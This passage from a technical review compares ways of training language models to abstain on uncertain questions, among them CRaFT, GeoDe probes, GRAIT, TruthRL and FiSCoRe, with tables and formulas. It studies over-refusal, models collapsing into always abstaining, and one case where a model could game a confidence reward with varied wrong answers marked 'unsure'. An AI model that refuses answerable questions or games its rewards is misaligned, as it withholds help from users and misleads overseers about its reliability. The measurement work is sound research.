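The paper introduces a measure called the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which it defines by the area of a triangle on a graph of correct and wrong answers. If the original model answers a share $C_0$ of the questions correctly and a share $W_0$ wrongly, and the trained model's shares are $C$ and $W$, the definition simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = C - \frac{C_0}{W_0}\,W$$

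This is the point score from the worked example, with the error penalty $c$ set to $C_0/W_0$. The original model and a model that always declines both score zero. Unlike the honesty score, it ranks model B above model A in the earlier example, because it counts the answers that training corrected. But the penalty still depends on the original model's accuracy. An error cancels out 0.4 correct answers for Llama 2 on Natural Questions and 4.1 for Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

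*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* compares CRaFT with labels based on accuracy alone, using the same number of training examples and the same four-to-one mix for both. The models were trained on MMLU or TriviaQA and tested for transfer on ARC-Challenge and Natural Questions. The table gives the paper's results as percentages of all test questions, with the score multiplied by 100.

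| Model and test | Accuracy only: correct | Wrong | THS | CRaFT: correct | Wrong | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 38.5 | 12.9 | 23.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 16.2 | 27.6 | 4.7 | 15.8 | 22.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 44.5 | 39.6 | 11.3 | 43.9 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.8 | 38.1 | 11.1 | 54.7 | 35.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 |
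| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 17.2 | 25.6 | −0.1 | 19.0 | 27.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 63.9 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 53.3 | 9.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.4 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 74.1 | 12.7 | 21.4 |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal. It has the higher score in all eight comparisons, but in seven of them it made the model decline more questions and give fewer correct answers.

Most of the extra refusals were reasonable. On MMLU, Llama 3 declined another 22.6 questions per 100, which resulted in 10.6 fewer correct answers and 12.0 fewer errors. Its net accuracy on those questions was about 47%, compared with 75% on everything the other version answered. A user who gives errors and correct answers equal weight would gain slightly. On ARC-Challenge, the same user would lose, because Llama 3 gave 5.3 fewer correct answers and only 3.5 fewer errors. The score there rises by 9 points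 only because it penalizes errors so heavily.

Testing the two parts of CRaFT separately gives mixed results. Ranking by certainty without the rehearsal step raised Llama 2's score by 0.5 to 2.4 points over accuracy-only labels. For Llama 3, it raised the score by 6.8 points on MMLU and 1.7 on ARC-Challenge but lowered it by about 6 on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, it gave about four more correct answers and two to five more errors per 100 questions with either model. Ranking by certainty therefore reduced refusals on TriviaQA, but adding the rehearsal step raised them above the level with accuracy-only labels.

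Llama 3's large gain on MMLU also depends on how many examples the rehearsal step uses. The model scores 34.0 with the 1,000 examples used for the main result, and between 27.7 and 31.2 with the three other sizes tested. All four scores beat accuracy-only labels, but the lowest is barely above the 27.2 from certainty ranking alone.

Zhu and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on CRaFT, later repeated the TriviaQA comparison with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. CRaFT still beat accuracy-only labels, by 4.8 points for Llama 2 and 2.5 for Llama 3. But the training method affected the error rate more than the choice of examples did. After training on CRaFT's examples, Llama 2 answered 28.1% of the questions incorrectly with LoRA, compared with 12.9% when the researchers trained all its weights.

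### Finding the boundary inside the model

Instead of measuring certainty from the model's answers, An and colleagues look for uncertain questions in its activations. They first have the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and mark each answer right or wrong. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations $x$ whether the model's answer will be right:

$$P(\text{known}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

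Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The boundary is where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, so that the predicted probability is 50%. The signed distance of a question from this boundary is

$$d(x) = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If the length of $w$ is 2, a question with $w \cdot x + b = 3$ is 1.5 units from the boundary on the known side and has a predicted probability of 95%. A question with $w \cdot x + b = 0.2$ is 0.1 units away and has a predicted probability of 55%.

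The researchers apply the probe to the rest of the TriviaQA training set, about 77,600 questions, and keep the quarter farthest from the boundary. Questions on the known side keep their reference answers, and those on the unknown side get refusals. Because the probe both selects the questions and labels them, a question can count as known even if the model would have answered it wrongly. One version, GeoDe, reads the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers. Another reads them after the model has written its answer.

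The probe does much worse near the boundary. Among the tenth of questions closest to the boundary, it ranks a known question above an unknown one less than 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. An and colleagues call this region the gray zone.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA and three other question sets. The reported score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering the questions that the original model got right and one for declining those it got wrong. The table compares the version that reads only the question with R-Tuning, which labels each question from a single answer, and with unfiltered probe labels.

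| Model and test | R-Tuning | Probe labels, no filter | Farthest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ (science exams) | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
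| Qwen3 8B, SciQ | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The filter beat R-Tuning in every row, by 2.7 to 5.3 points for Llama and 0.5 to 2.9 points for Qwen. The version that reads the model's answer also beat R-Tuning in all eight comparisons. Smaller Qwen models improved in seven of eight comparisons, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model did not improve on Natural Questions.

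Filtering also raised Qwen's refusal rate on questions about invented entities to 94.5%, from 78.2% with R-Tuning. Both versions refused about 67.5% of questions that contradict common sense. An and colleagues suggest that familiar subjects make a model overconfident.

### Cleaner labels or a different training set

A filter can remove wrong labels, change the share of refusals, reduce the number of examples and make the remaining ones easier, all at once.

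GeoDe's gains seem to come from its filter rather than from better probe labels. Without the filter, probe labels beat R-Tuning in only 7 of 16 comparisons across both models and both versions of the probe. Adding the filter improved the results in all 16.

Having fewer examples doesn't explain the gains either. An and colleagues trained Qwen separately on three equal-sized sets: the quarter of the questions farthest from the threshold, a quarter from the middle and the nearest quarter. The resulting models scored 77.6, 74.6 and 73.2 on TriviaQA. Training on the farthest half gave 75.6, and keeping less than a quarter also lowered the score, to 73.4 for the farthest eighth and 68.1 for the farthest sixteenth. These last two sets may have had too few examples or only very easy ones, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

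The share of refusals is harder to rule out, because An and colleagues select by distance alone and don't control the mix of answers and refusals. In a separate experiment with the training set fixed at 20,000 examples, a larger share of known questions increased both correct answers and errors. A change in the mix therefore moves both numbers in the same direction. Estimates from the published scores, however, suggest that the farthest quarter gave one or two more correct answers per 100 TriviaQA questions than the middle quarter, and one or two fewer errors. The mix may explain some of the filter's effect, but probably not all of it.

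Zhu and colleagues tested borderline examples most directly. Their method, GRAIT, trains Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU with one answer for every four refusals. They kept that ratio and varied only which known questions supplied the answers: those with the highest accuracy, those with the lowest accuracy above the threshold, or a random selection.

| Known questions kept | MMLU: correct | Wrong | ARC-Challenge: correct | Wrong |
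|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 50.4 | 6.9 | 70.2 | 8.7 |
| Random | 61.4 | 20.5 | 78.7 | 15.6 |
| Lowest accuracy | 64.0 | 25.3 | 79.7 | 19.0 |

The model declined 43% of the MMLU questions when trained on the most secure known examples and 11% when trained on the least secure, although the number of training examples and the share of refusals among them were the same. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is the probability the model assigns to the correct option, so sampling noise can't be the cause. A question with an accuracy of 0.55 is correctly labeled as known at a 0.5 threshold. Borderline examples can therefore have a large effect even when every label is right.

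Training on known questions near the threshold made the model refuse less, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. This is the opposite of what the static conflict account predicts. These questions probably taught the model to answer when uncertain, since without them nearly all the training targets for uncertain questions were refusals. Dropping borderline questions from only one side of the threshold can therefore have a similar effect to moving the threshold.

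Leaving out the questions near the threshold can make the choice of threshold almost irrelevant. GRAIT scored between 36.3 and 37.4 on the Truthful Helpfulness Score at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. CRaFT counted 1,629 MMLU training questions on which the same model's accuracy was above 0.99, enough to supply all 1,000 known examples, so GRAIT probably used the same known questions at every threshold.

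A developer who already samples ten answers per question can use a simpler filter, which keeps only questions with all ten answers right or all ten wrong. When An and colleagues tried this with Qwen, it scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions, up from 75.0 and 58.7 for R-Tuning. These gains are nearly half those from the probe filter that reads only the question. The simpler filter also beat the probe filter that reads the model's answer on TriviaQA, where that version scored 75.6, and tied it on Natural Questions.

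If training didn't change the model's answers, the probe filter that reads the question gave about as many correct answers on TriviaQA as R-Tuning and roughly two fewer errors per 100 questions. The ten-answer filter avoided one or two more errors than the probe filter but lost two or three more correct answers, so it is better only if you think an error is about twice as bad as a correct answer is good.

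### Questions the training left out

Dropping the middle band from training leaves the model with no targets for questions of that kind. Users will still ask them, and the model must either answer or decline. Its choice will depend on the training examples closest to the dropped band and on the share of refusals in the training data.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the model may decline most questions near the threshold. Replacing random known examples with the most secure ones reduced correct answers by 11.0 per 100 MMLU questions and errors by 13.6. The questions that Llama 3 stopped answering therefore had an average accuracy of about 45%. They are more likely to have been questions near the threshold than a mixture of very easy and very hard ones, though such a mixture could have the same average.

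In the worked example with 1,000 invented questions, suppose a developer leaves out the 260 with accuracies from 0.3 to 0.7, and the trained model answers every question above that range and declines every question below it. The model's total score then depends on what it does with those 260 questions.

| Behaviour on the 260 middle questions | Correct | Wrong | Score at $c = 1/9$ | Score at $c = 1$ | Score at $c = 3$ |
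|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all | 504 | 156 | 487 | 348 | 36 |
| Declines all | 372 | 28 | 369 | 344 | 288 |
| Answers those at 0.5 or above | 469 | 91 | 459 | 378 | 196 |

When a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, answering all the middle-band questions scores almost the same as declining them all. A benchmark scored this way would barely distinguish a model that had learned to answer them from one that had learned to decline. At a penalty of 3, the difference is 252 points. A developer should therefore test the trained model on held-out questions from the middle band, even if the training data had none.

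A developer could also use the probe to choose that behaviour directly, by applying it to each new question and having the system decline whenever the predicted probability was below a threshold. The threshold could be changed later without retraining the model. An and colleagues didn't include this option in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning on the filtered questions works better than using the probe alone.

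## Thresholds set by instruction or by reward

A developer who builds a threshold into the training labels can't change it later without labelling and training again. That is awkward for an assistant that answers questions about both films and drug doses, which may need different thresholds. One alternative is to state the threshold in the prompt, so that a user can choose it for each question. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the rewards for correct answers, refusals and errors determine the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than refusing.

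### One model for ten thresholds

Cheng and colleagues made ten versions of the Idk dataset, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and trained one model on all of them together. They adapted a technique called hindsight relabelling, which changes the instruction to fit a response that already exists. Each question begins with a sentence giving the model's "current knowledge expression confidence level", which they calculate as

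$$\text{level} = 1.1 - \tau$$

A level of 1.0 therefore means the most lenient threshold and 0.1 the strictest. An eleventh version of the dataset has a level of 0, and all its targets are refusals.

A question with three correct samples in ten, like the one about Gimli, passes the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It appears eleven times in the combined data, with a correct answer at levels 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and a refusal at the other eight. A question with ten correct samples has ten answers and one refusal. Because the number of answers equals the number of correct samples, the combined data preserve the sampled accuracy, although each version has only binary labels.

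On TriviaQA, the combined model had a truthful rate of 75.91%, compared with 74.75% for the model trained only at a threshold of 1.0. This is weak evidence that the extra detail helped. The combined model gave slightly fewer correct answers (27.4% against 28.6%), and its truthful rate was higher only because it declined more questions labelled unknown, which earns full credit even if the model would have been right. It also saw more than three times as many training examples, with three passes through eleven datasets against ten passes through one.

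More usefully, one model could replace ten. At each threshold, the combined model gave about as many correct answers and justified refusals as a model trained for that threshold alone, and its truthful rate was always higher. But Cheng and colleagues report results only for thresholds that appeared in training, and only as totals. Totals can change as expected from one threshold to the next even when the model's decisions on individual questions are inconsistent across thresholds.

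### Checking decisions across thresholds

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests individual decisions. Under its definition, a model complies with a stated threshold if it answers when its own probability of being correct exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. To comply, the model must be free to abstain, have a usable estimate of that probability, and compare the estimate with the threshold in the prompt.

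Nobody can observe the estimate directly, but it limits which decisions are possible. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, its estimate is at most 0.5, so it must also decline at 0.75. Writing $d(q,t) = 1$ when the model answers question $q$ at threshold $t$ and 0 when it declines, a compliant model satisfies

$$t_1 < t_2 \;\Rightarrow\; d(q,t_1) \geq d(q,t_2)$$

For example, answering at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 but declining at 0.9 fits any estimate between 0.75 and 0.9. Declining at 0.5 but answering at 0.75 is inconsistent with every estimate. Passing this check doesn't prove compliance, because a model that always answers or always declines also passes.

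The main tests used 12 checkpoints, taken from four open models at three stages of training. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and were asked 1,000 trivia questions at five thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99. On an average of 13.5% of the questions, a checkpoint abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which no compliant model would do if its estimate stayed the same. The rate ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. Stating a threshold might change a model's estimate, which would explain some of these reversals even if the model compared the numbers correctly. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 also made the checkpoints abstain 5.5 percentage points less often on average, although a higher threshold should never make a model abstain less.

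How often the models made impossible decisions depends partly on what counts as abstaining. The main grader, a language model, judged the content of the whole reply. Under a stricter rule that counts only refusals in the first sentence, the three OLMo 3 checkpoints made impossible decisions on 32% to 54% of the questions, and the other nine on at most 2.3%. Those nine rarely refused in the first sentence, so their low rates don't show that they followed the threshold.

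At a threshold of 0.75, where one error cancels three correct answers, all 12 checkpoints also scored worse than a model that always declines.

### The reply format outweighs the threshold

An added line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain" had a much larger effect than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which models abstained, without and with this line.

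| Model | No line: no threshold | 0.5 | 0.9 | With line: no threshold | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |

With the added line, the models abstained on 92% of questions at a threshold of 0.9 and 93% at 0.5. A developer who tried only 0.9 might conclude that the models were being suitably careful. Their abstention rate had little room to rise, but four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the line also had rates that changed by at most 3.4 points.

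The line gives the model a way to decline and restricts the form of its reply. Giving it a way to decline seems to matter more, since an instruction to keep the reply short lowered abstention to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%.

Larger models may respond better to stated thresholds. In a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a model that always declines.

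Commercial models are also sensitive to the reply format. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on true-or-false logic questions. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The models chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" nearly as often when it replaced "Unknown", and one response described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" made little difference on multiple-choice questions with four substantive options.

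With the extra option removed, the models got about 66% of the questions they had abstained on right, which the researchers take as proof that they could have answered. That seems too strong, since a coin toss would get 50%. At 66% accuracy, answering is worthwhile only if an error is less than about 1.9 times as bad as a correct answer is good, so a cautious user would have preferred the abstentions. But the prompt didn't include an instruction to be that cautious, and a reader who saw only the abstentions couldn't tell what level of doubt had caused them.

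### When the model is told its chances

The checkpoints may have ignored the threshold because they had no usable estimate to compare with it. To test this, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 70%, a compliant model gives the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstains at 0.9.

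The researchers scored each model's response to the threshold on a scale where following the rule exactly gets 1 and ignoring it gets 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The test is imperfect for some of them, because the responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability.

Two larger models did considerably better, with Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31, so they could partly compare two numbers given in a prompt. But when the abstention line required them to judge their own answers and supply one of the numbers themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Phi-4.

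### Training on thresholds in the prompt

Training might teach a model to follow a threshold when prompting alone doesn't. The OLMo 3 experiment from the worked example presented each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions in four ways: without a rule, with an instruction never to abstain, and with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The training target was always an answer in the first two cases and depended on the threshold in the other two.

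The table shows the share of test questions the trained model answered and the results of a later run with four thresholds.

| Threshold in the prompt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 64% | 27% | 5% |

The first model answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Its training did not include 0.3. At 0.9, only 3.3% of its training questions had an answer as the target, so it had in effect learned one real threshold and one instruction to decline. This gave it little basis for adjusting to other thresholds.

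With four training thresholds, the share of questions with impossible decisions fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, and the model scored better than always declining at the untrained thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. This suggests that the ten closely spaced levels used by Cheng and colleagues were a sensible choice. But the evidence comes from a single run with 50% more training examples, so the number of thresholds may not be the only cause. The model also failed a test that the researchers had set beforehand, because its decisions at each untrained threshold matched the training rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring trained one.

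The learned caution also depended on the exact prompt, which is a more practical weakness. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised the first model's coverage at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%, and the second model's to 93%. A user could easily add such a sentence without meaning to change the threshold. The model trained by hindsight relabelling also relies on a fixed opening sentence, so it would need the same test before anyone depended on it.

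Not every model failed this way. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the same two thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, it scored 0.088 points per question more than it would have by always declining. This result also comes from a single run.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can compare the model's confidence with the threshold instead. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests a version in which the model first answers the question and is not allowed to abstain. In a new conversation, the model is then shown the question and its answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The program reads the probability the model assigns to "True" and averages it over both orders of the two options.

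This raw number is a poor guide to accuracy, so the researchers recalibrate it on questions with known answers. They use isotonic regression, which fits the observed share of correct answers with a curve that never falls as the raw number rises. The program passes the answer on only if the recalibrated probability exceeds the threshold. Impossible decisions can't occur, because the estimate doesn't depend on the threshold.

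The next table compares this method with the abstention line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Scores are in points per question, calculated from the published results, and each error deducts $t/(1-t)$ points. Giving every correct answer and no wrong ones would score about 0.47 at each threshold.

| Threshold | Line: coverage | Line: score | External: coverage | External: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
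| 0.5 | 7% | 0.05 | 46% | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 0.03 | 17% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | −0.05 | 4% | 0.01 |

At 0.5 the external threshold is clearly better. Per 100 questions, it gives roughly 33 correct answers and 13 wrong ones, while the abstention line gives about 6 correct and 1 wrong. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 neither method does much better than declining every question. Most of the advantage at 0.5 comes from answering more questions. When the researchers compared equal numbers of answers, they found no clear difference in how well the two methods selected them.

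These figures are also somewhat favourable because the recalibration questions came from the same collection as the test questions. After recalibration on TriviaQA, the method answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, another trivia collection, at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than always declining. After recalibration on PopQA, it was safe but cautious on TriviaQA. A developer therefore needs labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the method beat always declining with 200 labels but not with 100.

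The external threshold requires an additional query for every answer. But for a developer who wants to change the threshold after training, the evidence so far is stronger for an external threshold than for one in the prompt.

### How rewards set a threshold

Reinforcement learning needs no known or unknown label. If a correct answer earns $r_c$, a refusal $r_a$ and an error $r_w$, the break-even point from the worked example becomes

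$$t = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. If the reward for an error were −3, the threshold would be 0.75.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

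$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose ten responses to the Gimli question include three correct answers, six errors and one refusal. With TruthRL's rewards the average is −0.3, so the correct answers are 1.3 above it, the refusal is 0.3 above it, and the errors are 0.7 below. Training therefore encourages both "Gimli" and refusing. If "Gimli" later makes up more than half of the answers, the average becomes positive and a refusal falls below it.

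The threshold therefore applies to the model's current accuracy throughout training. Fixed labels reflect only what the original model could do, so CRaFT needed a rehearsal step to find questions whose labels would soon be out of date.

Because responses are compared within a group, every $A_i$ is zero if all ten are wrong answers, and the model learns nothing from the question even though it ought to refuse. It first needs to produce at least an occasional refusal. Jha and colleagues made this happen by fine-tuning their model on refusals before reinforcement learning. If all ten responses are refusals, the model gets no encouragement to start answering again. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which models trained with abstention as an option could collapse into always abstaining.

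### Rewarding agreement among answers

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* presents FiSCoRe, which uses GRPO with a different reward. The model always writes a short answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. The method measures how many of the model's other answers to a question agree with the current one, rather than how often the model answers that question correctly.

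For each training question, the model produces ten responses at temperature 1. A smaller language model then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other when read with the question, so different wordings of the same fact count as agreement. If $|C_i|$ is the size of the group containing response $i$, the confidence reward is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |C_i| \geq 5 \text{ and the response says "sure"} \\ 1 & \text{if } |C_i| < 5 \text{ and the response says "unsure"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

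The full reward adds 4 points for a correct answer and 2 for the right format. One test question asks for the name of Coca-Cola's juice business. Suppose six of ten responses give the correct answer, "Minute Maid", two give "Simply" and two give "Fanta".

| Answer | Group size | Reward with "sure" | Reward with "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute Maid | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Simply | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Fanta | 2 | 2 | 3 |

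A coarse measure such as entropy gives the whole question one value, so it would label all ten responses "sure" or all ten "unsure", and some labels would be wrong either way. FiSCoRe can reward confidence in "Minute Maid" and doubt about "Fanta" on the same question. After training, Llama 3 8B produced this mix of answers and marked only the six correct ones "sure". A comparison model trained with an entropy-based signal also gave six correct answers but marked five of them "unsure". This is one chosen example, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

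The cut-off of five is set by hand, not by a ratio of rewards. Both kinds of wrong confidence lose one point, so "sure" has the higher expected reward when there is a better than even chance that at least four of the other nine responses agree. This is the case once the model gives the answer about 39% of the time. If agreement matched accuracy, this threshold would suit a user who considers an error about 0.65 times as bad as a correct answer is good. Raising the cut-off to eight would raise the threshold to about 71%.

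Agreement among responses doesn't always match accuracy, which gives TruthRL's three-valued reward an advantage. If six of the ten responses had been "Fanta", FiSCoRe would have given a higher reward to "Fanta" with "sure" than with "unsure". TruthRL gives that error −1 however often the model repeats it. FiSCoRe avoids some of these cases by removing training questions with an entropy below 1. With natural logarithms, that excludes every question on which seven or more of the original model's ten answers agree. But the model then gets little training in expressing doubt about the errors it repeats most consistently.

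FiSCoRe still needs the reward for correct answers. Without it, a model can collect the confidence reward by giving ten different wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". When the researchers removed the accuracy reward, the model abstained on almost everything.

### What the finer signal gains

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ParaRel and tested them on ParaRel and three other question sets. They compared FiSCoRe with R-Tuning and with GRPO-SE, which uses the same algorithm as FiSCoRe but a coarse, entropy-based signal. As in the GeoDe tests, the score is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for answering and for abstaining.

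FiSCoRe beat GRPO-SE by 3.6 to 11.8 points in all six comparisons on the three datasets outside the training data. On ParaRel itself, it was 0.4 points ahead with Llama and 2.4 points behind with Qwen.

Counts of answers make the difference easier to judge. The F1 score for answering is twice the number of correct answers, divided by the sum of the number of questions the trained model answers and the number the original model got right. If training corrected few of the original errors, the published scores therefore give an estimate of the number of errors. For Llama on TriviaQA, the estimates per 100 questions are as follows.

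| Model | Correct | Wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 32 |
| R-Tuning | 26 | 16 |
| GRPO-SE | 47 | 18 |
| FiSCoRe | 62 | 19 |

FiSCoRe gives about 14 more correct answers than GRPO-SE for roughly one more error, a trade almost any user would accept. It avoids nearly two errors for each correct answer it loses. R-Tuning avoids about 0.4 errors per correct answer lost, slightly fewer than declining at random would. It learned its refusals from ParaRel, and they evidently didn't transfer well to ordinary trivia.

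On ParaRel, R-Tuning scores higher than FiSCoRe with both models, for example 79.0 against 74.3 with Llama. But answers that training corrected do not raise the score, and FiSCoRe answered 59.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.8% for the original Llama and 40.5% for R-Tuning. The published figures imply that FiSCoRe also made more errors, about 20 per 100 questions against between 8 and 14 for R-Tuning. Its lead in correct answers is larger than this difference, so many users would prefer FiSCoRe here too.

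It is less certain how much of this comes from judging each answer separately. The accuracy reward has four times the weight of the confidence reward, and the results improved steadily as its weight increased. FiSCoRe and GRPO-SE also used differently prepared training questions. A cleaner test would give both methods the same questions and accuracy reward, and change only the confidence signal.

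FiSCoRe also made generation take three to four times as long as with the original model, because the model writes a full answer before marking it "unsure", along with the tags that separate the two parts. A model trained with a three-valued reward can refuse without writing an answer first.

Both methods fix the threshold during training, which again makes it hard to change later. Some researchers have tried stating the threshold or penalty in the prompt during reinforcement learning. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, one such attempt left decisions insensitive to the threshold, and in another, by Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), a single model responded only weakly to the stated penalty. In the latter study, models each trained for one penalty did better, and at high penalties they beat an external threshold. Where the penalty for errors is high and unlikely to change,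 training for it may be worth the loss of flexibility.

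## Abstention training when the model is given retrieved documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering and add the best-matching passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A label based on what the model can answer from memory may then be wrong. If a passage names Gimli, a model that never gets the question about the dwarf right from memory can still answer it, and training it to refuse would teach it to ignore the passage. A passage about Thorin Oakenshield could instead lead a model that knows the answer to give the wrong name.

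Both effects were large in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, which tested Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese factual questions. The model answered 40% of them correctly without documents, 86% when one of ten passages contained the answer, and 11% when none did. The researchers chose irrelevant passages that resembled the question, so the passages were easy to mistake for useful ones. Of the questions the model knew, it answered 78% correctly without documents. With ten irrelevant passages, it answered 14% correctly and half incorrectly, and declined the rest.

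### Labels for four states of knowledge

What the model should do depends on its memory and on the documents.

| | A document contains the answer | No document contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from memory |
| The model doesn't know the answer | Answer from the document | Decline |

*Divide-Then-Align* (2025) had already used these four quadrants to build preference pairs, because models fine-tuned to use retrieved documents failed to abstain when neither the documents nor the models' own knowledge contained the answer.

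The researchers sorted the questions into the four SliCK grades using Qwen's greedy answers and 16 samples at temperature 0.5. They counted highly known and maybe known questions, which have at least one correct greedy answer, as known, and the rest as unknown.

The next experiment compared R-Tuning, which replaces the answers to unknown questions with refusals, and in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents in the training prompts. All training runs used the same questions. In-context fine-tuning had four versions, named here after the documents in their prompts.

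| Version | Documents in the training prompt | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant only | None with the answer | Reference answer if known, "I don't know" if unknown |
| Relevant only | All with the answer | Reference answer |
| Mixed | Some with the answer, some without | Reference answer |
| Combined | Examples from "irrelevant only" and "mixed" | As in those versions |

Training a model on the reference answer to a question it can't answer from memory is less risky than in ordinary fine-tuning if a retrieved document contains the answer. The model can then learn to find the answer in the document instead of guessing.

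### What the training did to Qwen

The next table gives correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores. The model declined the remainder.

| Training | No documents: correct | Wrong | Ten irrelevant: correct | Wrong | One relevant in ten: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 57 | 11 | 53 | 86 | 14 |
| R-Tuning | 32 | 49 | 8 | 20 | 79 | 14 |
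| Irrelevant only | 40 | 49 | 33 | 24 | 64 | 13 |
| Relevant only | 44 | 56 | 40 | 60 | 83 | 17 |
| Mixed | 44 | 56 | 43 | 57 | 82 | 18 |
| Combined | 41 | 58 | 41 | 53 | 83 | 17 |

With ten irrelevant documents, the untrained model declined 35.5% of the questions it could answer correctly. R-Tuning raised this to 67.8%, while training on irrelevant documents lowered it to 27.0%. The other three versions almost never declined such questions. The researchers conclude that R-Tuning makes over-refusal worse and in-context fine-tuning reduces it.

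R-Tuning's refusals look worse when compared with the untrained model answering from memory than with the untrained model given the same misleading documents. With those documents, the untrained model got few of these questions right, so R-Tuning lost only about 2 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 33 errors. But a developer could discard the documents and let the untrained model answer from memory. Compared with that, R-Tuning lost 32 correct answers and avoided 37 errors, while declining at random would have avoided about 45.

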